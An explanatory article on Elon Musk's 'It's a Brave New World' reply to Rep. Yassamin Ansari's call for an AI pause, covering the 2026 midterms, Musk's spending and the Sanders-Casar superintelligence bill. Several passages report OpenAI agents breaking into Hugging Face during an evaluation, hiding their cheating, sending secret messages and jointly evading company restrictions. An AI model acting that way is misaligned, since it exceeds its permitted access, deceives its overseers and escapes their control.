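# Elon Musk's "It's a Brave New World" reply to Yassamin Ansari's call for an AI pause

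## Musk, Ansari and the politics of AI in November 2026

On November 4, 2026, the day after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the AI industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Elon Musk reposted her call on X with the comment "It's a Brave New World". He did not say whether he agreed with her.

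Ansari is a Democrat from Arizona who entered the House of Representatives in January 2025. The technology press covered her call, including Tom's Hardware in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Musk owns X, the social network where he replied, and runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He also controls an AI developer of the kind a pause would restrict, and he was the largest Republican donor of the 2026 midterm elections.

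Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023. It makes the Grok models and the chatbot of the same name, which answers users' questions on X. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. The business is now called SpaceXAI, although much of the press still writes "xAI". SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus for a public share offering lists Musk as holding 82.4% of the votes, according to Novaknown's *Musk Lost a $458m Bet on the Congress* (2026). Other shareholders cannot outvote him, so in practice Musk decides what SpaceXAI builds and how fast.

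### Pause, slowdown, regulation and ban

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the models in training to surpass them. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive work. Definitions differ, and a law's reach depends on which one it uses. If a system outdoes every human at mathematics and programming but is bad at judging what a client wants, it might meet a legal definition based on "most" cognitive work but would not meet one based on "all".

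People who worry about such systems propose different remedies. Regulation sets rules for how companies build, test or release AI, and the work stays legal for anyone who follows them. A slowdown deliberately limits the pace of development; Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one in September 2026. A pause stops development above some level for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end, and in this debate it would apply to developing or deploying superintelligence.

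The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 shows how a pause differs from a ban, because it contains both. Its pause on advanced AI would last until new federal safety rules are in place, the Associated Press reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A company could therefore resume training larger models once the rules existed, but it could never lawfully build superintelligence.

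A person can consistently want one of these measures and reject the others. For example, someone might favor a slowdown among the leading companies but think a permanent ban would be foolish, or want a ban on superintelligence but no limits on today's models.

### How AI risk reached the campaign

By the autumn of 2026, some people in the AI industry were also calling for a pause. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 23, there were already "industry and government calls for a pause" on the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Barrett reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act that same day. A week earlier, Sanders had spoken in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation. He also wanted AI to be an issue in the election, then less than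 six weeks away. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, as quoted in Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026).

They had a concrete incident to discuss. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running a cybersecurity evaluation of the agents at the time.

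None of this means that AI decided the election. Three weeks before the vote, *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (Colvin, 2026) described a Republican Party bracing for losses over the president's performance, stubbornly high prices and an unpopular war with Iran, and did not list AI among the reasons. If that account is roughly right, Ansari spoke on November 4 for a new majority that voters had chosen mostly for reasons other than AI.

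### The midterm result and Musk's part in it

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) lists seven Senate seats they had flipped by the early hours of the next morning, in Texas, Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Maine. In Texas, James Talarico beat the Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, to become the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1988. Texas also elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, over the incumbent, Greg Abbott. The new majorities take over in January 2027. President Donald Trump will still have the veto, so an AI pause passed by a Democratic Congress might not become law.

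Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 election and then led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project. In May 2025 he said he would do "a lot less" political spending, adding, "I think I've done enough." *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that by June he was quarreling openly with Trump about a domestic policy bill. The two later reconciled. Colvin reported that Musk gave more than $276 million between July and mid-October 2026 alone to help save the Republican majorities.

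The best-sourced figure for Musk's giving over the whole cycle is $486 million, which Bloomberg published on December 3. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes the report. The figure counts donations to candidates and committees, including $41 million that earlier totals had missed. Industrialists Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, whom Mesa ranked second among the cycle's donors, had given $150 million.

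Several other published totals differ mostly because they cover different things. Mesa's own figure was $445.6 million, from federal filings that ran only to October 14. Adding the late $41 million gives Bloomberg's number. The New York Times arrived at $474 million by counting disclosed gifts to both state and federal groups since January 1, 2025, again with federal records only to October 14. In Stanciuc's breakdown of that count, roughly $16 million went to state efforts, and subtracting it leaves $458 million, the figure Forbes used. *民主党取得惊人胜利后，马斯克悄悄删帖了！* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives $442 million with no account of what that includes.

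The highest total is $515 million, a CNBC figure cited in Porter (2026), *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*. It matches the Times's broader count plus the late money. The true total could be higher or lower, but half a billion dollars is a fair round number. The Times thought its own count was almost certainly too low, partly because Musk had also given "dark money", donations through groups that need not disclose their donors. However, Porter reported that Musk's own super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums) refunded him $20 million after the election, and neither Bloomberg's total nor CNBC's appears to subtract it.

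Musk backed 106 candidates for the House and Senate, and more than half of them won. The widely repeated count of 19 winners understates this because it came from Forbes at midday on November 4, when 47 had lost and 40 races were still open, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Deletes Posts Urging Republican Votes After Democrats Win US Midterms*. A month later Porter cited a BBC count of 44 defeats, three fewer than Forbes had already counted, so the two outlets must have called or classified some races differently. Assuming that every race has since been decided, the BBC's count leaves 62 winners and Forbes's leaves 59 at most.

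The Times estimated, according to Stanciuc, that Musk put about $212 million behind Paxton alone and about $224 million into Texas altogether, close to half of all the spending it had counted. Paxton still lost by more than 12 points, according to Novaknown. The 19 early winners were all in seats that Republicans expected to hold anyway.

Musk had also made himself a target. In September, Democrats announced that they would use him as a "lightning rod" in close races, Mesa reported. "This Senate seat doesn't belong to Elon Musk," Talarico told voters. Porter noted that Democrats have since pledged wide investigations into his businesses and his ties to Trump. About a fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025 came from the US government, Novaknown reported, and SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that a change of party control in Congress could affect its government relationships.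 Investors seem to have shared that concern. Tesla shares fell 3.3% after the vote and SpaceX shares fell 3.8%, a combined loss of more than $120 billion according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in *Elon Musk Deletes Smug Election Posts After They Backfire* (Landymore, 2026).

When Musk reposted Ansari's demand, he was responding to a member of a party he had just spent about half a billion dollars trying to defeat. Within weeks, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November, he said he felt "pretty foolish" about that spending and declared, "I'm not MAGA." Those remarks were about money and party, not AI.

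### The deleted "Vote red today!" post

On the morning of election day, Musk posted "Vote red today!" on X, a call to vote Republican. He had deleted it by the next day. He also deleted a pinned post from October 29 that urged votes for Republican Senate candidates and, Novaknown reported, predicted "the end of democracy" if the Democrats won. Forbes reported that he deleted the pinned post early on November 4, around the time Talarico claimed victory.

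The first confirmation came from Grok, which answered "True" when an X user asked whether Musk was deleting such posts. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, even though Musk controls the company that makes it. Better evidence came later from the fact-checking site Snopes, which found an archived trace of the deleted post, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk deleted ‘Vote Red today’ post after Republicans’ 2026 midterm losses* (2026), and from the New Republic, which published a screenshot.

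Musk gave no reason for the deletion and did not respond when the Associated Press sought comment after the election. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Scrubs Posts After Election Disaster* (2026) quotes a passage in which The New Republic suggested that he was embarrassed. That is only a guess, though the timing makes it plausible.

Musk's other posts that night were short and mostly jokes. As the results came in, he wrote, "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now." He then wrote that his "election-interfering space lasers" had not worked this time. Landymore found that Musk soon went back to promoting Grok and his companies, apart from a remark about a defeated voter-identification measure in California.

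## Ansari's demand for a pause, regulation and a ban

In a one-sentence post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Ansari said she wanted "a pause on advanced AI development", regulation of an "out of control industry", and "a ban on artificial superintelligence" at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1".

She did not say which models count as "advanced", how long the pause should last, who would enforce it or what superintelligence means. The effect of a law would depend on those details. A three-month pause on models larger than any yet built might barely affect the leading companies. A pause that covered every model at least as large as those already on sale, and lasted until a new agency was ready, could stop most of their research for years.

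### From a letter to Trump to a demand on Congress

Seven weeks earlier, Ansari had made a smaller request, for shared international rules that President Trump would have to negotiate. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 14 that House Democrats were circulating a letter from Ansari to Trump, urging the administration to "lead a coordinated international effort to establish a global framework" for AI development.

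Many of her colleagues were asking for something similar because the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was about to visit Washington. Representatives Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs argued for talks with Beijing in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to Trump on September 24 asking for US-Chinese coordination on safety testing and incident reporting.

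Ansari's November post went much further, calling for a pause and a ban as well as regulation. She wanted her own party to deliver them and did not mention other countries. The two positions are compatible, since a government can pause development at home while it negotiates abroad. She probably turned to her party because of the election. In September it controlled neither chamber and could do little more than petition the president.

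There is no good evidence that Ansari has sponsored or endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its announced sponsors are Sanders and Casar, and her post does not mention it. Other people connected her demand to the bill. On November 5, Coin Bureau, a cryptocurrency news account on X, summarized her demand and added that a bill to do "exactly that" already existed. Mark (2026) reproduced the post in *Democrats are pushing to put America's AI industry under federal control*.

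Her wording resembles that of Sanders, who called in September for an "immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development" and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. She may well have had the bill in mind. But members of Congress often share a bill's aims and dislike its details, so its terms should be attributed only to Sanders and Casar unless she adopts them.

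### How the Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence

The bill is still the most complete legislative version of the same three demands. Sanders and Casar announced it on September 3 and introduced the text on September 23. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a "broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system could therefore be illegal under the second definition without meeting the first.

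The bill text is narrower than the summary on the first point. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The summary's wording would also ban a system that only equals people across a broad range of work.

This difference could already matter. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), Axios reported. AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition would arguably make Astra illegal, but the definition in the text might not. The summary also does not specify whether AI would be compared with an average adult or a leading expert, which could shift the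 threshold by several generations of models.

Casar also said that systems showing "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would be banned. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan, however, described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and according to the sponsors' summary, the regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also tried to hide their cheating, which looks a lot like deceiving humans. OpenAI could not keep such a model under an outright ban, but under the milder reading it would only have to train the behavior out.

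### The pause and what would end it

Stan reported that the pause would cover AI systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A company with 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 in about 29 days.

Lawmakers have not settled on that number. Another bill in the U.S. Congress sets the threshold for an "advanced" system ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, which the same cluster would need about 290 days to reach. That bill also lets a cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, but crossing that threshold means extra paperwork and testing for developers, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would make them stop work.

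A company can tell beforehand whether it will cross a threshold of this kind, but the threshold measures how much computation goes into a system rather than how capable it is. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed number will gradually let more capable systems through. That may be why the bill pairs the threshold with definitions based on what a system can do.

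The pause would start at once and have no fixed end date. According to Stan, it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That could take a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open. A president who disliked the new department could leave posts empty, perhaps unintentionally prolonging the pause, or quickly fill them with people who would write permissive rules.

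### The regulator, the penalties and other countries

The new cabinet department would have an advisory board of AI experts. It would monitor the most capable models from development through use and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. After the pause, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department, Stan reported. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call. This is much closer to how the US government licenses nuclear plants than to how it treats software.

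People who violate or try to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business.

The bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on the success of these efforts.

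### What "day 1" could mean

The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Every bill that the current Congress has not passed, including this one, lapses then, but any member can reintroduce it on the first day. Ansari's deadline is therefore easy to meet if reintroducing the bill is enough.

She presumably meant more than that. House leaders usually reserve the lowest bill numbers for their priorities, and a bill for a pause could get one of those numbers. They can also use the rules the House adopts at the start of each Congress to send particular bills straight to a vote, as Republicans did with twelve bills in January 2025. The House passed one of them, the Laken Riley Act on the detention of immigrants, on January 7, and Trump signed it on January 29.

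The president supported that bill. An AI pause would be harder to pass, starting in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Democrats held 47 seats before the election, counting independents who caucus with them, so gaining seven would give them about 54. If the bill did pass, overriding Trump's veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every member voting, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so at least 13 Senate Republicans would have to vote to override.

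Trump would very likely use the veto. In September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that he wants to leave AI "exactly where it is". At the United Nations that week, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. Democrats could attach a smaller measure, such as money for a testing office or a duty to report incidents, to a spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to reject. But a full pause probably has to wait until Trump changes his mind or leaves office in January 2029.

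### The case for the demands

Sanders and Casar mainly warn about losing control of AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, they point out that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

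The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also argue that the law would only enforce what the companies had already said they would do. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised, in some form, to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and the sponsors contend that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

Some people inside those companies agree. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who backed the bill because superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements do not show how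 many of their colleagues share the worry.

The July break-in is good evidence for regulation, because a company lost track of its own agents and found out late. It is also decent evidence for a pause, if one thinks the next models will be harder to contain than the last. It supports a permanent ban less directly, because one can read it either as proof that developers will never control something smarter than themselves or as an engineering failure that better monitoring would fix.

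### China and the other objections

Opponents worry most about China. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead "by a lot", Roll Call reported. Two senior House Republicans have warned that China's growing dominance in AI threatens American economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They want Trump to back cheap American models. If the American lead is a few months, a pause of a year or two would erase it unless China paused too.

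Casar wants to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate with other countries, as the United States did over weapons during the Cold War. In remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he said there was still time to do this. Some in the technology industry have told him that a mandatory American pause should come only with an international agreement. According to Roll Call, Casar replied that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry".

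That reply is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not address China. A better answer would explain how an agreement could work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training. Because the two governments do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. Frontier training requires large numbers of specialized chips, which are harder to hide than software. It is unclear whether China would accept such inspections. Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", a more modest goal that is probably easier to reach.

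The two sides also disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled. Trump's argument assumes that whoever builds it will control it, while Sanders, in his September post, defines it as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control". If Sanders is right, building it first brings no advantage, and China has its own reasons to stop. If Trump is right, a country that stops alone could lose a great deal. An American pause before any agreement would therefore rely on Sanders being right, or on export controls holding China back long enough for the talks to succeed.

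A pause could also delay new drugs and slow economic growth at home, since AI models already help scientists and programmers, and better ones would presumably help more. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He is partly right, because specialized models for tasks such as predicting the shapes of proteins generally need far less computation than the threshold of 10^25 operations, so work on them could continue. But general-purpose models would stop improving, and the size of that loss would depend mostly on how long the department took to write its rules.

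The definition is the weakest part of the bill. Phrases such as "a broad range of domains" leave a lot for a regulator or a court to interpret, and with 20 years in prison at stake, a cautious company might build only systems far less capable than those the bill bans. A developer also cannot be certain what a system can do until it has trained it, and by then it may have committed the crime. The sponsors partly address this by requiring plans and approvals before development, so that the department can stop a risky project early. This works only if the department can predict a system's abilities better than its developers can.

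Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously. But he did not endorse the ban and said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Axios mentions other critics who regard talk of an AI apocalypse as advertising for the industry and would rather Congress dealt with human-scale harms.

### How Democrats responded

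As far as is publicly known, the party's leaders in Congress had not adopted Ansari's agenda by early December, and neither chamber had voted on the bill. Republicans controlled both chambers until January, so a vote was unlikely in those weeks.

Senior Democrats had plans for the technology industry, but they talked mostly about investigations. Robert Garcia, the top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote "LAWYER UP" soon after the networks called control of the House. Senator Ron Wyden posted one word, "Subpoenas". Mark excerpts a report by The Verge that includes both statements and predicts tougher rules for AI and data centers. Garcia's committee would matter to any new department because it handles reorganizations of the executive branch.

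Democrats considering 2028 presidential runs had already moved toward regulation. ABC News reported that in September Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom's order does not include a pause or a ban.

The election gave Ansari some reason to think voters cared about AI. In an NBC News exit poll reported by Coin Bureau, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. But the question combined two subjects. Tom's Hardware reported that most voters rejected data centers where the issue was on the ballot, and that the backlash came from worries about electricity bills, noise and other local effects. Voters with those worries do not necessarily want Congress to outlaw superintelligence.

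## Musk's reply, its possible meanings and how it was reported

Musk replied "It's a Brave New World" by reposting Ansari's post with a comment, which X shows above the original. He has more than 200 million followers on X, so he put her demand in front of far more people than she could have reached alone. People use this format both to endorse posts and to ridicule them, so it is poor evidence of what he thought.

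The English wording of Musk's reply appears in Milwaukee Sun's *It's a brave new world*, a story republished from the Indian news agency ANI. 东方财富网's *美国民主党欲推动超级AI禁令* (2026), a Chinese financial portal's copy of a report by the news service 财闻 (Caiwen), gives the same words without the apostrophe in "It's". Either Musk left the apostrophe out and ANI added it, or Caiwen dropped it. Both versions capitalize "Brave New World" like a title.

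None of the reports gives the exact time of the post, but they narrow it down to about a day. Musk must have replied before 17:42 Beijing time on November 5 (4:42 a.m. in Washington), when 凤凰网's *民主党议员呼吁暂停研发AI，马斯克评论：这是个“美丽新世界”* (2026) went online. The portal dates the reply to November 5 "local time", and Caiwen also puts it on the day after Ansari's post. If both mean American time, Musk wrote it between midnight and 4:42 a.m. on the East Coast.

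The name of the picture file in the ANI story suggests a slightly earlier time. It includes the stamp 08:19 on November 5, with no time zone. If the stamp is in Indian time, that was 9:49 p.m. on November 4 in Washington. But news agencies often reuse pictures, so this is weak evidence. Musk probably replied during the night of November 4 to 5.

凤凰网 reported that Musk did not say whether he supported or rejected Ansari's proposal. As far as is publicly known, he has not said since. None of the three reports mentions a reply from Ansari.

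### Shakespeare, Huxley and the everyday phrase

The phrase comes from Shakespeare's play *The Tempest*, written in about 1611. Miranda has lived since early childhood on an island with her father, Prospero, the overthrown duke of Milan. Near the end, she sees a group of shipwrecked nobles and exclaims, "O brave new world, / That has such people in't!" "Brave" meant splendid at the time. Prospero, who knows that the group includes the brother who stole his dukedom and the king who helped him do it, answers, "'Tis new to thee." Miranda's praise is sincere, but the audience also knows what these men did.

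Aldous Huxley took the title of his 1932 novel *Brave New World* from the line. In the novel, a world government grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes and trains them in their sleep to like the lives it has assigned them. A drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. John, a young man who grew up outside this society and learned much of his English from Shakespeare, repeats Miranda's line with hope when he is invited to London, and later with disgust.

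Critics of AI companies can use the novel against them. Huxley's citizens worship the carmaker Henry Ford, consume what industry needs them to and accept constant amusement in place of freedom. Critics can easily compare a chatbot or a social media feed to soma.

Opponents of government control can also cite *Brave New World*, and one chapter suits them well. In it, Mustapha Mond, once a promising physicist and now one of the ten men who run the world, tells John that science is dangerous and that the government has to keep it "chained and muzzled". His government has also shelved thousands of labor-saving inventions because it thinks more free time would make workers less content. A state that stops research to keep society stable is fairly close to what an opponent of an AI pause fears. There is no evidence that Musk had this chapter in mind, though, and most people who mention the book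 are thinking of the drug soma and the babies grown in bottles.

Many people say "brave new world" without thinking of either work. In everyday English the phrase describes any unfamiliar situation, such as using a self-service checkout for the first time, usually with a little irony. Musk's capital letters are slight evidence that he meant the novel, but many people also capitalize the everyday phrase.

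The Chinese reports could hardly preserve this ambiguity, because they translate Musk's words as 美丽新世界 (literally "beautiful new world"), the standard Chinese title of Huxley's novel. A Chinese reader therefore thinks of the book at once, while an English reader might hear only a common expression. This may partly explain why both Chinese reports discuss the novel and ANI's does not. 凤凰网 described the novel as depicting a highly technological world that keeps order through social control and manufactured happiness, and as warning that people can lose their freedom when technology and power combine.

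### Mockery of the demand

Musk was most likely mocking Ansari's demand, although the evidence is all circumstantial. He had just spent heavily to keep her party out of power, and his other posts about the result were sarcastic, including those about data centers in space and lasers that interfere with elections.

His views on government control suggest the same. Ansari wanted Congress to step in first. According to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Musk proposed in July that rival AI companies review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort.

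A superintelligence ban would also be awkward for Musk's business. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reported that Musk planned to rename the company because Trump had ordered that AI be called "super intelligence". The new name does not prove that the company is building anything Ansari would ban, since Trump's label also covers ordinary AI. But Musk had announced the name a month earlier, so he could easily have found her demand funny.

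Soon after the reply, by November 11, Musk was mocking Anthropic's fears about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). This is limited evidence that his reply was also mocking, because Anthropic is a competitor. He could think the danger is real and still enjoy teasing a company that warns about superintelligence while trying to build very capable AI.

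The main difficulty with this reading is that the reply is so mild. Musk can be much blunter about attempts to stop AI projects. When Senator Sanders called for a halt to new data centers in December 2025, the two men "traded sharp words online", according to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk Exchange Sharp Words* (2025). Musk may have become more careful by the time he replied to Ansari, and a vague joke was safer than an insult. He had just deleted his call to "Vote red today!", and the Democrats who were about to control congressional investigations had less reason than ever to go easy on him.

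### A remark on the new politics

Musk may instead have been commenting on the election, since "it's a brave new world" is a natural thing to say when power changes hands. Two days earlier, a House Democrat's wish to stop advanced AI would have had little chance of a hearing in Congress, but now her party was about to set the agenda in both chambers.

The portal 凤凰网 suggested that Musk could have been satirizing a future in which Democrats try to restrict AI, or sighing that AI had become a central issue in American political struggles.

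His earlier joke about data centers in space supports the political reading, because it connected the election to the AI industry. He presumably meant that Earth had become a less welcoming place to build them. If so, he was thinking about what a Democratic Congress would do to AI before he replied to Ansari, and her post gave him an example.

Musk's choice of her post counts somewhat against this reading. Anyone who wanted to remark on the election in general had hundreds of better posts to share that night, with maps, seat counts and victory speeches. He probably meant to comment on her demand for an AI pause, or at least on AI politics. In practice, this reading is hard to separate from mockery, because a person can marvel that Washington is seriously discussing a ban on superintelligence and also think the ban is ridiculous.

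### A remark on AI itself

On another reading, the "new world" is the one AI is creating, and Ansari's post is a sign of how strange it has become. Musk wrote something very similar in January 2023, when he responded to New York City's public schools blocking ChatGPT with "It's a new world. Goodbye homework!" He seemed to be remarking on how much the technology had changed.

This would also fit the fatalism he had expressed in the summer. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) describes a July interview in which he took a philosophical view of AI's advance. He recorded it the day before OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Someone who thinks that people might as well enjoy the ride could respond to a proposed ban by simply remarking that things have become interesting.

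However, Ansari's post only said what she wanted Congress to do, and did not mention a new AI model, an accident or a scientific result. In his 2023 remark, Musk went on to name a specific effect of the technology, the end of homework, but he added nothing similar in his 2026 reply. This makes the politics around the post a simpler explanation of his reply than the technology.

### Partial sympathy

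Musk might also have partly agreed with Ansari. He had called for a pause in 2023, and *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "the danger of AI is very significant at this point". Someone who knew only those two facts might expect him to welcome her demand and use Huxley's title to warn about where AI is heading.

The best evidence against reading Musk's reply as agreement is how he responded when he did agree with a call to slow AI. *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* (Prior, 2026) reports that he posted "Dario is right" after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that September. He could have written "she is right" above Ansari's post. Perhaps he did not want to praise a Democrat the day after such a defeat, but then he could have said nothing.

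Musk's earlier call for a pause is also weaker evidence of agreement with Ansari than it looks. Three months after making it, he said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. He could have expected that appeal to fail and still dislike a law that might pass. Ansari also combined three proposals, and Musk could like one without wanting the others. He may share some of her worry about AI, but his reply gives no sign that he agrees with her remedies.

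Musk may also have had no settled meaning in mind. He had posted even less about an earlier attempt to stop AI construction. According to Antara, in *Elon Musk’s One-Word Response Ignites Fight Over US AI Data Center Ban*, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, complained on X about a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause the construction of AI data centers. Musk answered "hmm". According to the headline, that word ignited a fight, although Musk took no position in it. He sometimes points his followers to a subject and leaves the arguing to them, and he could have been doing the same in his reply to Ansari.

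### Three reports of the reply

At least three news organizations reported the reply: ANI in India, and 凤凰网 and Caiwen in China. They agree on what Musk wrote and what Ansari demanded, but differ widely in how confidently they describe Musk's attitude.

凤凰网 was the most careful of these outlets about what Musk meant. It presented the reply as his return to public comment after news that he had deleted his pro-Republican posts overnight. It then quoted some X users, summarized Huxley's novel and ended with its two suggested readings of the reply. It cited only "social media platforms", so it seems to have relied on the posts and not on interviews.

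In the version on 东方财富网, Caiwen called the irony self-evident and treated the reply as both an ideological statement and a risk warning for investors. It argued that once politicians start to limit a technology, computing power and cash flow alone no longer determine an AI company's value. It said investors cannot precisely price a ban whose boundaries are unclear, so they mark down everything it might affect. That is a sensible point about the proposed ban, but it is Caiwen's own, since nothing in Musk's five words concerns share prices.

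ANI opened its story with the neutral word "reacted" to describe Musk's reply to Ansari, but it used "fires back" in the headline, which turns an ambiguous remark into a counterattack. The rest of the story places the reply among his sarcastic election posts and mentions the victory speech in which James Talarico compared his campaign to David's fight with Goliath. Talarico counted Musk among the powerful forces he had faced. This context is accurate and makes mockery seem more likely, but ANI had no statement from Musk confirming that he meant the reply as mockery.

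The Milwaukee Sun version also reports that stock futures fell overnight on concerns about what the election meant for the technology industry. Mark, the blogger who passed on Coin Bureau's summary of the demand, included X posts about a crash in semiconductor shares. Neither shows that Ansari or Musk moved the market. Investors at the time were reacting to much bigger news, the change of control in both chambers.

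Other outlets focused on Ansari. The Tom's Hardware headline was about her call for a ban, a pause and regulation. Mark's post covers her demand and the Sanders and Casar bill but doesn't mention Musk's reply. This focus was reasonable for readers who wanted to know what Congress might do, since Musk has no vote there and had not taken a position.

### The X users 凤凰网 quoted

凤凰网 reported that most X users did not seem to accept Ansari's argument, and quoted four who attacked her. One joked that Democrats had talked about gas prices and health care until November 2, and that after winning on November 3 they wanted to ban all computers. Two others insulted her intelligence, and one of them added that her idea would never happen. The fourth called the idea possibly the stupidest ever, because other countries would race ahead if the United States stopped.

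Only the last of these contains an argument, the familiar objection about China and other rivals. The joke about computers is funny but inaccurate, because Ansari asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and neither would affect an ordinary computer.

The portal also quoted three users who criticized Musk. One, playing on "brave" in his reply, asked what could be braver than deleting most of one's political posts within 48 hours. Another said that Musk has no position on AI because he has no principles. The third thought that Musk wanted a pause because Grok was losing to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that stopping the race would send everyone back to the starting line.

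The premise of that last theory has some support. Musk reportedly renamed a group chat of SpaceX's AI engineers "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). The company was renting data center capacity to rivals, including Anthropic and Google. If the report is accurate, Musk himself thought his company was behind.

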